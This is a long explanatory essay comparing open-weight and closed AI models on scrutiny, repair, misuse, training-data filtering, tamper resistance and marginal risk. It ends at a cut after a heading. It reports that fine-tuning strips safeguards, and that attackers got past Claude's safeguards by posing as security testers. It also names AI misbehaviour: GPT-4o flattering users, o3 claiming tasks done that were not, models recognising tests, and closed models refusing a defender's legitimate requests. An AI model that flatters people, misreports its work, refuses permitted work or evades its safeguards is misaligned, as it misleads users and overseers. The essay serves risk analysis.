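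A planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident, so Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's open-weight model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigating agent renamed "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

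Karvonen and colleagues then asked whether tools that read internal activity would help an AI model predict the results of such experiments. They tried three tools on two open-weight models, and none led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. The tools sometimes provided useful information, but about as often they missed what mattered or misled the predictor. One tool explicitly described a cause in only 0.6% of the cases that had one. The test excluded methods that change a model's internal activity, so those may still be more useful. In the Gemma case, changing the question and asking again worked, and a customer of a closed service can do that too.

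Results on detecting lies are more encouraging. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese open-weight models whose developers had trained them to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts. The researchers tested the models with 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. The models sometimes answered correctly, so they must have had the knowledge. When asked to judge its own answers, a censored model spotted falsehoods nearly as well as an uncensored model. Simple detectors based on internal activity were about as accurate and took less compute to run.

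Casademunt and colleagues also retrained the models on general examples of honesty, which made them more truthful about the censored subjects. No method removed all the falsehoods. The researchers did most of this work on models small enough for a single graphics chip, although the strongest methods also worked on R1.

Open weights have so far been more useful to researchers for running experiments than for looking inside models. Sheshadri and colleagues used them to build models with known faults, which anyone can use to try a new detection method. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar but smaller experiment from earlier, in which the researchers trained a model to keep a word secret and recovered it both by asking questions and by reading internal activity. Closed developers also benefit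 from this research. Anthropic employees co-wrote three of these studies, all of them on other companies' open-weight models.

### Whether the repair reaches users

A publicly known flaw that hasn't been fixed is worse than an undiscovered one, because attackers read the same reports as defenders. Log4j, a free component that programs use to record their activity, had a flaw called Log4Shell that let attackers take over a server by getting it to record a certain line of text. The flaw went unnoticed in public code for eight years, until a security researcher at Alibaba reported it in November 2021. The maintainers released a fix within weeks, but companies had built Log4j into so many products that their customers often didn't know they had it, and vulnerable copies stayed in use for years.

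Open-weight models spread in the same way. A company may fine-tune a model and sell it as part of a product to someone who has never heard of the original. If the developer then releases corrected weights, the company has to repeat its fine-tuning on them and test the product again. The correction is also less certain than a software patch, which can delete a faulty line of code. Retraining usually makes a bad behaviour rarer without removing it, and it can disrupt other behaviour.

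In the earlier example of 1,000 reviewers with a 30% blind spot, if only 60% of copies get the repair, the chance that a given copy ends up protected is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 60% is illustrative, since a developer who has released weights has no good way to count who updates. If reviewers find the fault, the unrepaired 40% of copies are in more danger than before, because the flaw is now public.

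Closed developers' best argument is that they can withdraw a faulty model from every user. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then replaced it with the previous version for everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month and could not be withdrawn in the same way.

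A closed developer who repairs every copy needs only about 92 reviewers to match the 42% that the open developer gets from 1,000 reviewers with the same skill and the same blind spot. If those were the only differences, a closed model with a decent outside testing programme would be safer than an open one with a crowd of reviewers.

Reviewers who can only send queries may also have a bigger blind spot. If limited access raises it from 30% to 60%, the closed developer's reviewers can't find more than 40% of faults, however many reviewers there are. Much of the disagreement between open and closed developers about scrutiny is over how many more kinds of fault people can find with the weights and how many copies get repaired. The 2026 studies suggest that reading a model's internal activity doesn't yet reduce the blind spot by much. Retraining the model and testing it without filters probably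 reduce it more, but nobody in these studies measured by how much.

A closed developer also has to want to fix the fault. GPT-4o's flattery was easy for ordinary users to notice, and it embarrassed OpenAI. Outsiders who can only send queries can find less obvious faults too, such as o3's claims to have finished tasks it hadn't done, which Casademunt and colleagues mention. But they could miss a fault that appears only after a rare trigger, and the developer might have little reason to look for it. Central control also spreads mistakes quickly. OpenAI had released the flattering version of GPT-4o as an update, through the same channel it later used for the repair.

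One comparison of open-weight and closed models gives no clear answer about which are safer. *DeepSight* (2026) tests 14 models on what it calls frontier risks, including deception and manipulation. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi-K2-Thinking scored highest, with 74.93%, just ahead of two closed OpenAI models, GPT-4o with 73.64% and GPT-5.2 with 73.14%. But Kimi also had the worst score for manipulation, so the ranking depends heavily on how much weight each risk is given.

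The result shows that an open-weight model can do about as well as closed ones on such tests. It is little evidence about the effect of scrutiny, because Moonshot finished training the model before the public could download it. Outsiders who study released weights can help the developer improve the next model and warn people who use the current one, but scrutiny before release can do more. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the British and American government testing institutes examined the model's hacking abilities in July 2026. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so it could still have acted on what they found.

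## What changes for misuse when weights are released

A company that runs a closed model can monitor how people use it, withdraw it, and keep its safeguards on. It gives up all three controls when it releases the weights. For accidental faults, the main problem is that fixes reach users slowly. Misuse is harder to deal with, because someone who wants to use a model for harm has no reason to install the fix.

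### Monitoring and withdrawal

Every request to a closed service passes through the developer's computers. The developer can check who its customers are, look for patterns across many conversations and ban people who break the rules. This can work even if monitoring misses most bad requests. If it notices only 2% of them, it has about a 98% chance of noticing someone who sends 200 (1 − 0.98^200). That figure assumes the requests are independent, so it is too high, since a wording that gets past the monitors once will probably do so again. But a long campaign still gives the developer many chances to notice it.

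Requests to a downloaded model never reach the developer. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer therefore can't detect abuse or trace a harmful act back to its source. It also can't ensure that AI-generated pictures and text are labeled, because people who run their own copy can leave the label out. Companies that host open-weight models could monitor their customers, but anyone who wants to avoid monitoring can choose a laxer host or run the model privately.

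Investigators can recover some of this visibility. Casper and colleagues describe statistical methods that use a model's weights to work out which earlier model it came from. These would help the police once they had seized an altered model, but not if they didn't know it existed.

The second control is withdrawal. When OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, everyone lost access to it, including people who liked it. OpenAI can't do this with gpt-oss-120b. If someone discovered that the model made a serious crime much easier, OpenAI could publish a warning and a safer version, but would-be criminals would keep the old one. Hugging Face could also delete its copy. Bengio and colleagues think such removals are a significant barrier for many casual users, but motivated people can find a copy elsewhere.

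A closed developer can therefore release a model on fairly limited evidence, watch what happens and correct its mistakes, whereas an open developer has to anticipate what people might do with the weights for as long as copies exist, including with tools that don't exist yet.

An open release can also make closed models less safe. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Attackers can experiment on their own copy for as long as they like without alerting the closed models' developers.

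### Why safeguards come off

A model learns most of what it knows in pre-training. Refusal training comes later and changes much less. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. A model that refuses to explain something dangerous may therefore still contain the explanation, and further training only has to remove the wrapper. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of open-weight text models with disabled safeguards already exist, so a user who wants one doesn't need to know how to make it.

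Harmless fine-tuning can have a similar effect. For example, a law firm might train a model on its old contracts. The training rewards good legal text and never rewards a refusal, so the adjustments that improve the model's drafting can also disturb the ones that made it refuse. The firm might not notice, because it would have no reason to test its contract software with questions about weapons.

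O'Brien and colleagues tested a defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. When they fine-tuned the protected models on Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology, the protection quickly wore off.

Filters outside the model are even easier to remove, because they are separate programs that whoever holds the weights can choose not to run. Casper and colleagues still think releasing filters with the weights can be very valuable. An honest company can then use them in its own products, although they won't stop anyone who means harm.

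### The harm people have documented

The best-documented harm from altered open models is child sexual abuse imagery. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) describes the arrival of open-source image models in 2021 and 2022 as a "significant step-change" that allowed wider misuse by people with and without technical skills. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have since become the most common tools for making this material.

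The main figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to remove it. *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that in 2025 IWF analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. That was 14% more than in 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). All the growth was in video, which rose from 13 items to 3,443. This implies that still images fell by about a third. In the first half of 2026, however, the IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images, about 40% more than in the whole of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

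These are counts of what the analysts found and assessed, so they depend partly on where the analysts looked. AI-generated material is still a small share of the abuse imagery the IWF handles. The totals also cover every kind of AI tool, so they don't show how much of the material came from open models.

The IWF has more direct evidence about altered models. In December 2025, its analysts found 202 custom models on a single dark-web forum, including some that reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims. Offenders make such models by fine-tuning a general image model, which they can do on an ordinary home computer. The resulting files are small and work offline, so saved copies remain usable after a website deletes the file. The developer of the original image model can't see these versions, withdraw them or restore the safeguards. Britain has made it a crime to adapt a model to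 make abuse images or to distribute the result, as Free Press Journal notes, but enforcing the law depends on police finding the offenders.

There is less evidence about text models. Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models that people had fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. This shows that some people want such tools, but not how much damage they have done with them.

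Biological weapons are among the most feared harms, but so far the fear is based on projections. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build such weapons. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, especially when a release is permanent, but it is much weaker evidence than the 202 models on a forum.

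The evidence on images doesn't apply easily to biology. An offender who makes an abusive image has already done harm, whereas someone with instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and skill. But that evidence does show that some people will remove the safeguards from a released model and share the result, and that nobody can then get rid of it.

### Taking dangerous material out of the training data

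Fine-tuning can easily bring back knowledge that a model has learned to withhold, but it should be harder to use it to add knowledge that the model never had. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on the full data, and the others on data without material about dangerous biology.

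The filter had two stages. A program first checked each document against a list of specialist terms, and more than 90% of documents contained too few of them to need further checking. The rest went to a small AI classifier, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, which separated documents containing worrying knowledge from those that only used words such as "pathogen". The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list had flagged. These made up over 8% of the documents and included many harmless ones.

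They then gave the models an existing multiple-choice exam on virology and related subjects. The questions are harmless but serve as a stand-in for more dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second version that didn't show the choices side by side. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably drop.

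The most important test was whether an attacker could restore the filtered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the filtered subjects, over 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights). The filtered models resisted substantially throughout and lasted more than ten times as long as models with protection added after training. The Wikipedia text that had weakened circuit breaking had no effect on them.

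This is a strong result, but the attack lasted only about 17 hours on two chips, and a determined group could continue for much longer. Casper and colleagues say that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and fine-tuning, so the realistic aim is to make this difficult. They also say it is unclear whether attackers would struggle to get suitable training text.

Filtering is also weaker when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

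O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone with a tool for finding the right documents could use it without the model. This argument is more convincing when the user is a trained biologist than when the user is a novice, who may need the model to explain the documents. However, a model that knows no virology may also be bad at looking it up. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, but they know of no test of whether this holds for large models.

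The models were also tiny by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. The exam measured factual knowledge, so its results are only indirect evidence of whether a model could help someone fix a laboratory procedure that keeps failing.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make the finished model hard to alter. In tamper-resistant training, they simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and adjust the weights so that the attack works less well. Inventors of these defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands of harmful examples or more. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

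One likely reason for the gap is that developers train against a narrow set of attacks and real attackers can try others. Casper and colleagues suggest training against more varied attacks, or starting during pre-training. They also say that methods applied after pre-training may never be able to remove some kinds of knowledge completely.

Research in 2026 has mostly moved towards the earlier stage, pretraining. *DETER* (2026), a November paper on tamper resistance, summarises a study by Rathi and Radford, who removed individual tokens from the training data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had removed whole documents. Removing tokens preserved more of the model's useful knowledge, and the effect was stronger in larger models. That is encouraging for frontier developers, but the largest model in the study had only 1.8 billion weights, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining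 Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

The protein study examines whether filtering is equally durable in models that learn from biological sequences, whose developers have relied heavily on it. It measures durability by the computing power needed to recover the lost ability. This seems a better measure than the number of steps, because it is closer to what an attacker would have to pay.

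Filtering also depends on labeling the data correctly, and nobody can label trillions of tokens without mistakes. A method called SGTM tries to avoid this problem by steering dangerous knowledge into a separate part of the network, which the developer then deletes. *DETER* reports that SGTM resists hostile fine-tuning and can do better than filtering when the labels are imperfect. A developer could in principle keep the full model for trusted users and release the reduced one. *DETER* investigates whether developers can use the dangerous text that filtering would discard to make a model harder to fine-tune on the same subject.

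Not every attempt has worked. O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching their models false facts about dangerous biology, and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. OpenAI also found one form of filtering ineffective when it tested gpt-oss before release. It is hard to tell why filtering worked in one case and failed in another, because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how. Publishing those methods would help other developers protect their open-weight models without requiring anyone to release more weights.

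### Why filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity

Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering works best when developers remove a whole scientific or technical field. It works less well against general tendencies, such as toxic language, or against very narrow scientific topics. They leave open whether it can limit abilities, such as hacking, that are closely tied to useful ones.

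Dangerous biology is a fairly good target for removal from training data because much of it consists of specialist facts. A model can write software, translate letters and explain tax law without knowing how a particular virus spreads between mammals. Removing the virology papers makes the model less useful to virologists, but most other users won't notice.

Hacking depends much more on ordinary programming. Someone who understands how a program handles memory can repair a flaw or exploit it. A developer could delete every hacking manual from the training data and still get a model that works out attacks from its general understanding of code. Deleting the code as well would ruin the model for programmers, who are among its main customers, and for the security teams that Huang wants to help. Consistent with this, removing cybersecurity data lowered the hacking score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1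 Pro only modestly.

Filtering doesn't do much about abusive images either, since offenders supply the missing material themselves when they fine-tune a model.

### Closed models and costly hardware

People misuse closed models as well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The attackers had got past Claude's safeguards partly by presenting the work as legitimate security testing.

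Keeping Claude closed didn't prevent the attack, as defenders of open weights can fairly point out, but Anthropic noticed it, banned the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had used a downloaded model, its developer could have done none of this, and the public might never have learned that AI was involved. Comparing the number of reported cases for open and closed models would therefore be misleading, because developers of closed models can see misuse and report it, whereas misuse of a private copy usually becomes known only if someone finds the results.

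Closed weights can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. A stolen model would pose much the same risks as an open-weight one, without giving honest researchers the benefits of open weights.

The more specific reply, from Tse and colleagues, is that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. An offender can alter an image model at home, but Kimi K3 is far too large for an ordinary home computer. For now, this probably keeps most lone criminals from altering the strongest open models themselves.

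But only one group has to alter the model because, as Tse and colleagues also say, a single modified version can spread to many users. Those users still need somewhere to run it, but they can rent hardware or pay someone else to host it. The barrier also falls over time, because computing power becomes cheaper and the released weights remain available.

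## How much risk an open release adds

Someone who misuses an open-weight model might have done the same harm with a search engine, a closed model or an older open-weight model. Counting the harm people do with a model therefore overstates the harm its release causes. A better measure is marginal risk, which is the expected harm if the developer releases the weights minus the expected harm if it doesn't. Expected harm is the sum of the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Marginal risk can be negative, because a release also helps people who prevent harm.

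### An example with invented numbers

Suppose criminals launch 1,000 serious attacks on companies each year, 10% of them succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A developer then releases the weights of a strong coding model. Attacks become cheaper, so criminals launch 1,200 a year. Defenders use the same model to find and fix holes in their software, and the success rate falls to 8%. The expected harm is now 1,200 × 0.08 × $1 million, or $96 million a year, so the marginal risk of the release is minus $4 million a year.

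If few companies used the model for defence and the success rate of attacks stayed at 10%, the harm would rise to $120 million, a marginal risk of $20 million. Defenders would have to cut the success rate by a sixth, to about 8.3%, to cancel out a 20% rise in attacks.

The answer also depends on what the developer would do instead. Suppose it could sell access to the model as a closed service, which would help defenders nearly as much as an open release, keep out most criminals and reduce the harm to $90 million. Releasing the weights would then be $6 million worse than selling access, but still better than shelving the model.

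Rare disasters can outweigh all of this. If the release also doubles the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it adds another $10 million a year in expected harm. The original $4 million net reduction in harm then becomes a $6 million net increase. Nobody could detect such a small change in probability from past records, so two people who agree about ordinary hacking can still disagree about whether the release does more harm than good.

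### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for estimating marginal risk, one kind of misuse at a time. One of their own examples is sexual imagery that people make of others without consent:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups who alter pictures of public figures or people they know.
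2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People have long made such pictures with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had used older techniques to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the pictures, and a nonprofit coordinates removals across platforms.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. People can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the result, others can use it with much less skill than Photoshop requires.
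5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them from spreading, but platforms and police can act against models made specially for this purpose.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. For example, better safeguards on future models won't affect the ones already released.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk here, but little when it comes to automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for such searches, and attackers already had other tools for them. Defenders can also run the same searches, with better access to their own systems.

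The framework is useful partly because researchers often skip its steps. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Several had shown that a model could do something harmful but did not examine how much harder the same thing would be without the model.

The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024. It assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and that improving models won't drastically change the balance between attack and defence. That seems less likely to hold now. Zhang points out that defenders have to guard against every hole, when an attacker needs only one, and that they can't fully trust unreliable AI tools with important systems. Zhang also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that attackers would have the advantage, at least in the short term.

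Kapoor and colleagues say that their steps are not enough to decide whether to release a model. The steps don't include weighing the risk against benefits such as research and competition, or considering the downsides of keeping a model closed, and they can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### The moving baseline

Each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model raises the existing risk by 5%. The total risk then rises by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though every release passed a test that allowed only a 5% increase. After fifteen releases, the risk would more than double. To keep the total increase from ten releases to 5%, each model could add only about 0.5%.

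Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend justifies a different threshold. A stricter approach would be to fix the baseline at a date, such as 1 January 2025, and compare every later model with what people could do then.

A fixed baseline, however, might require the tenth developer to withhold a model hardly different from the ninth, which anyone can already download. Defenders of open release argue that withholding it changes very little, because a criminal who can't get the tenth model will use one of the other nine. They are right about that single decision, since the developer would give up the benefits of release and gain almost no safety.

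The reply works only if the models are equal at the dangerous task. Two models with the same average score may differ on the one step where attackers usually get stuck, or one may run on much cheaper hardware. The reply also doesn't cover the first open model to reach a new level of ability, since nothing equal is public yet. Delaying that model's release is valuable if defenders use the time, even if a competitor will reach the same level in a few months. And if every developer releases because it expects a competitor to do so soon, each one helps make the others' prediction true. A limit that applied to all developers would solve this, but a single developer can't impose one.

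The baseline can also move in the other direction. Tse and colleagues mention compulsory checks by companies that make DNA to order. If those checks worked, an attacker could do less with any given model, so releasing it would add less risk.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Other developers had mostly reported how often their open models refused harmful requests, which shows little about what happens after someone trains the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead took the role of attackers with skilled engineers, relevant data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch.

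The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused, and it kept its other abilities. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology training covered the use of a web browser and expert material, including laboratory procedures with errors inserted by another model. The hacking training used 264 challenges from security competitions. The researchers compared the biology version with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They compared the hacking version only with o3.

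The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the hacking version scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges. In five simulated networks, where a model had to chain several steps into a complete attack, every model scored 0% unless it had hints. (The paper reports some success with hints and the model card reports none. OpenAI used slightly different versions of the model for the two documents.)

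The biology version came closer to o3. It beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing, but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four more tests run by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies the risks of biotechnology, the biology version averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than R1-0528 with a web browser. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

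These results gave OpenAI two reasons to release the model. On absolute risk, the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained versions stayed below the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. On marginal risk, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance what was available.

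OpenAI began the study by comparing gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when their developers released them partway through. Both new models were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss on biology. This strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss, although the model itself was no safer than before.

Wallace and colleagues retrained their own model, gpt-oss, for harm but did not retrain its rivals. This difference supports their conclusion that gpt-oss added little to what people could already do. With the same training, the rivals would probably have scored higher, so gpt-oss would have added even less.

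Other limitations make the study less reassuring. The researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they didn't restore the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, so a real attacker might get further. OpenAI was also judging its own product. It did ask METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent.

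Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline moves. They say developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of small steps could bring open models to a dangerous level. They also expect that even small open models may eventually reach "High" if progress continues. OpenAI's method would suit newer models better than a test of refusals, but its August 2025 results can't replace a new test. Bengio and colleagues warn that such testing has become harder because models more often recognise when they are being tested.

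### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model can do well on written questions about laboratory work without being much help to a beginner at the bench. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial between June and August 2025 to test how much AI helps beginners. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI models (77 people). The trial therefore measured what AI adds to existing tools, as an estimate of marginal risk requires.

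The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus they produced was harmless. They got goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and their filters for dangerous questions were switched off.

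The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

Some results suggested that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate stages, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. Pooling the data from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit.

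AI helped less with assembling DNA, where the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work to a model.

The trial does not rule out that AI helps novices. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It gives better evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase on a typical task.

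The trial is weak evidence about newer models. Participants had Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 for most of it, and got GPT-5 only in the seventh week. Better models may make fewer mistakes with DNA, and people may become better at using them. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. They also tested only beginners, and supplied the laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. AI might help a trained biologist more, because they would ask better questions and notice more wrong answers, or less, because they have less left to learn.

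All the models in the trial were closed, but a closed model with its filters off is a reasonable stand-in for an open-weight model of similar ability without its safeguards. The trial's implications for open models therefore depend on when those models reached the level of the closed models of mid-2025.

### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On the index used for the estimate, which combines many tests of ability, the average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate of the lag was three months. By either figure, open models had probably caught up with those in Hong and colleagues' trial by around the end of 2025. The trial is therefore fairly relevant to the open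 models of that time but much less relevant to Kimi K3.

The lag in hacking ability seems longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in AISI's tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But in October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cybersecurity index. The two institutes use different tests, so the gap may not have widened again, but the result is a reason not to assume that it will keep shrinking.

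The lag of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models gives a rough forecast of when a dangerous ability will become available for download. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks on a computer network from beginning to end. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Adding the lag to April suggests that the first open-weight model will do the same between August and November 2026.

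No open-weight model appears to have done so yet. Kimi K3 came closest to the frontier among the open models that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, had examined by July. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and that it failed at the hardest levels of a test based on 41 flaws in Chrome. K3 was released before the forecast period began, so its failure doesn't count against the forecast. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, came out within the period, but Moonshot had removed cybersecurity data from its training. An average lag over many tasks also can't reliably predict the date for one very hard task. Still, the forecast period has passed, so either the open models are late or nobody has published a successful test.

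An open model can add substantial marginal risk even if it lags only slightly behind closed ones. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, so most criminals couldn't use it. An equally capable open model released six months later would still greatly increase the capabilities available to them. According to The Decoder, AISI also found that the open models were much cheaper to run and that their safeguards were easy to bypass, and warned that the narrowing gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

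Developers can give defenders some of that time back by releasing a model in stages. Z.AI first let selected security partners examine GLM-5.3, then offered access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. Tse and colleagues present this as a way to keep many of the benefits of openness with less risk. A staged release can't stop misuse after the weights are published, but it lets defenders repair some of the flaws the model finds before attackers have a copy.

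### The Hugging Face case

Open weights can help defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face reportedly switched to a Chinese open-weight model after closed models had refused its requests. David Sacks's account of this is second-hand, so some details may be wrong.

The story is plausible, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. A security team may need to understand how malicious code works, or check whether a flaw lets someone into its servers. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that closed developers would find it hard to distinguish legitimate searches for flaws from malicious ones. A strict filter blocks some defenders along with the attackers. A team with downloaded weights can run the model without the filter, and doesn't have to send confidential evidence of a break-in to another company.

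If Sacks is right, closed services are not always an adequate substitute for open weights in an emergency. One case isn't enough to establish how often this happens, how much worse the attack would have been without the model, or whether defenders gain more than attackers do. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's safeguards also didn't block requests for help with offensive hacking. In the invented example, defenders had to cut the success rate of attacks by a sixth before the release reduced total harm, and one success isn't enough to tell whether real defenders come close to that.

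Closed developers could also deal with the problem by giving approved security teams a version with fewer restrictions. But a company would have to get approval before it was attacked, and the smaller organisations that most need help may be the least likely to have applied.

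## Publishing research methods

A developer can keep a model's weights private and still publish how it made the model. A criminal who wants a working model today needs the weights, but a rival company with its own chips and engineers may learn more from a good paper on the methods. So the evidence about misuse of downloaded models isn't enough to decide whether developers should publish their methods.

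### What a methods paper contains

DeepSeek published both the weights and the main training method of its R1 model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team trained a first version, R1-Zero, to reason without giving it worked solutions written by people. The team started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which had finished pre-training, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. Answers earned rewards for being correct and for following a set format, and the training made the better answers in each group more likely.

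To decide how much better an answer was, the researchers compared its reward with the others in its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and *A*ᵢ determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that answer. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and, ignoring the reward for format, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so *A*ᵢ is about +1.73 for each correct answer and about −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

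After 10,400 rounds of this training, R1-Zero's score on a hard American mathematics competition had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. It had also begun to write longer answers and check its own work, although the researchers did not reward it for either.

Other researchers could use this description almost immediately. Within days of the paper's first version in January 2025, a group at the University of California, Berkeley reported reproducing the effect in a small model on an arithmetic game, for about $30 of computing time.

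### The case for publishing

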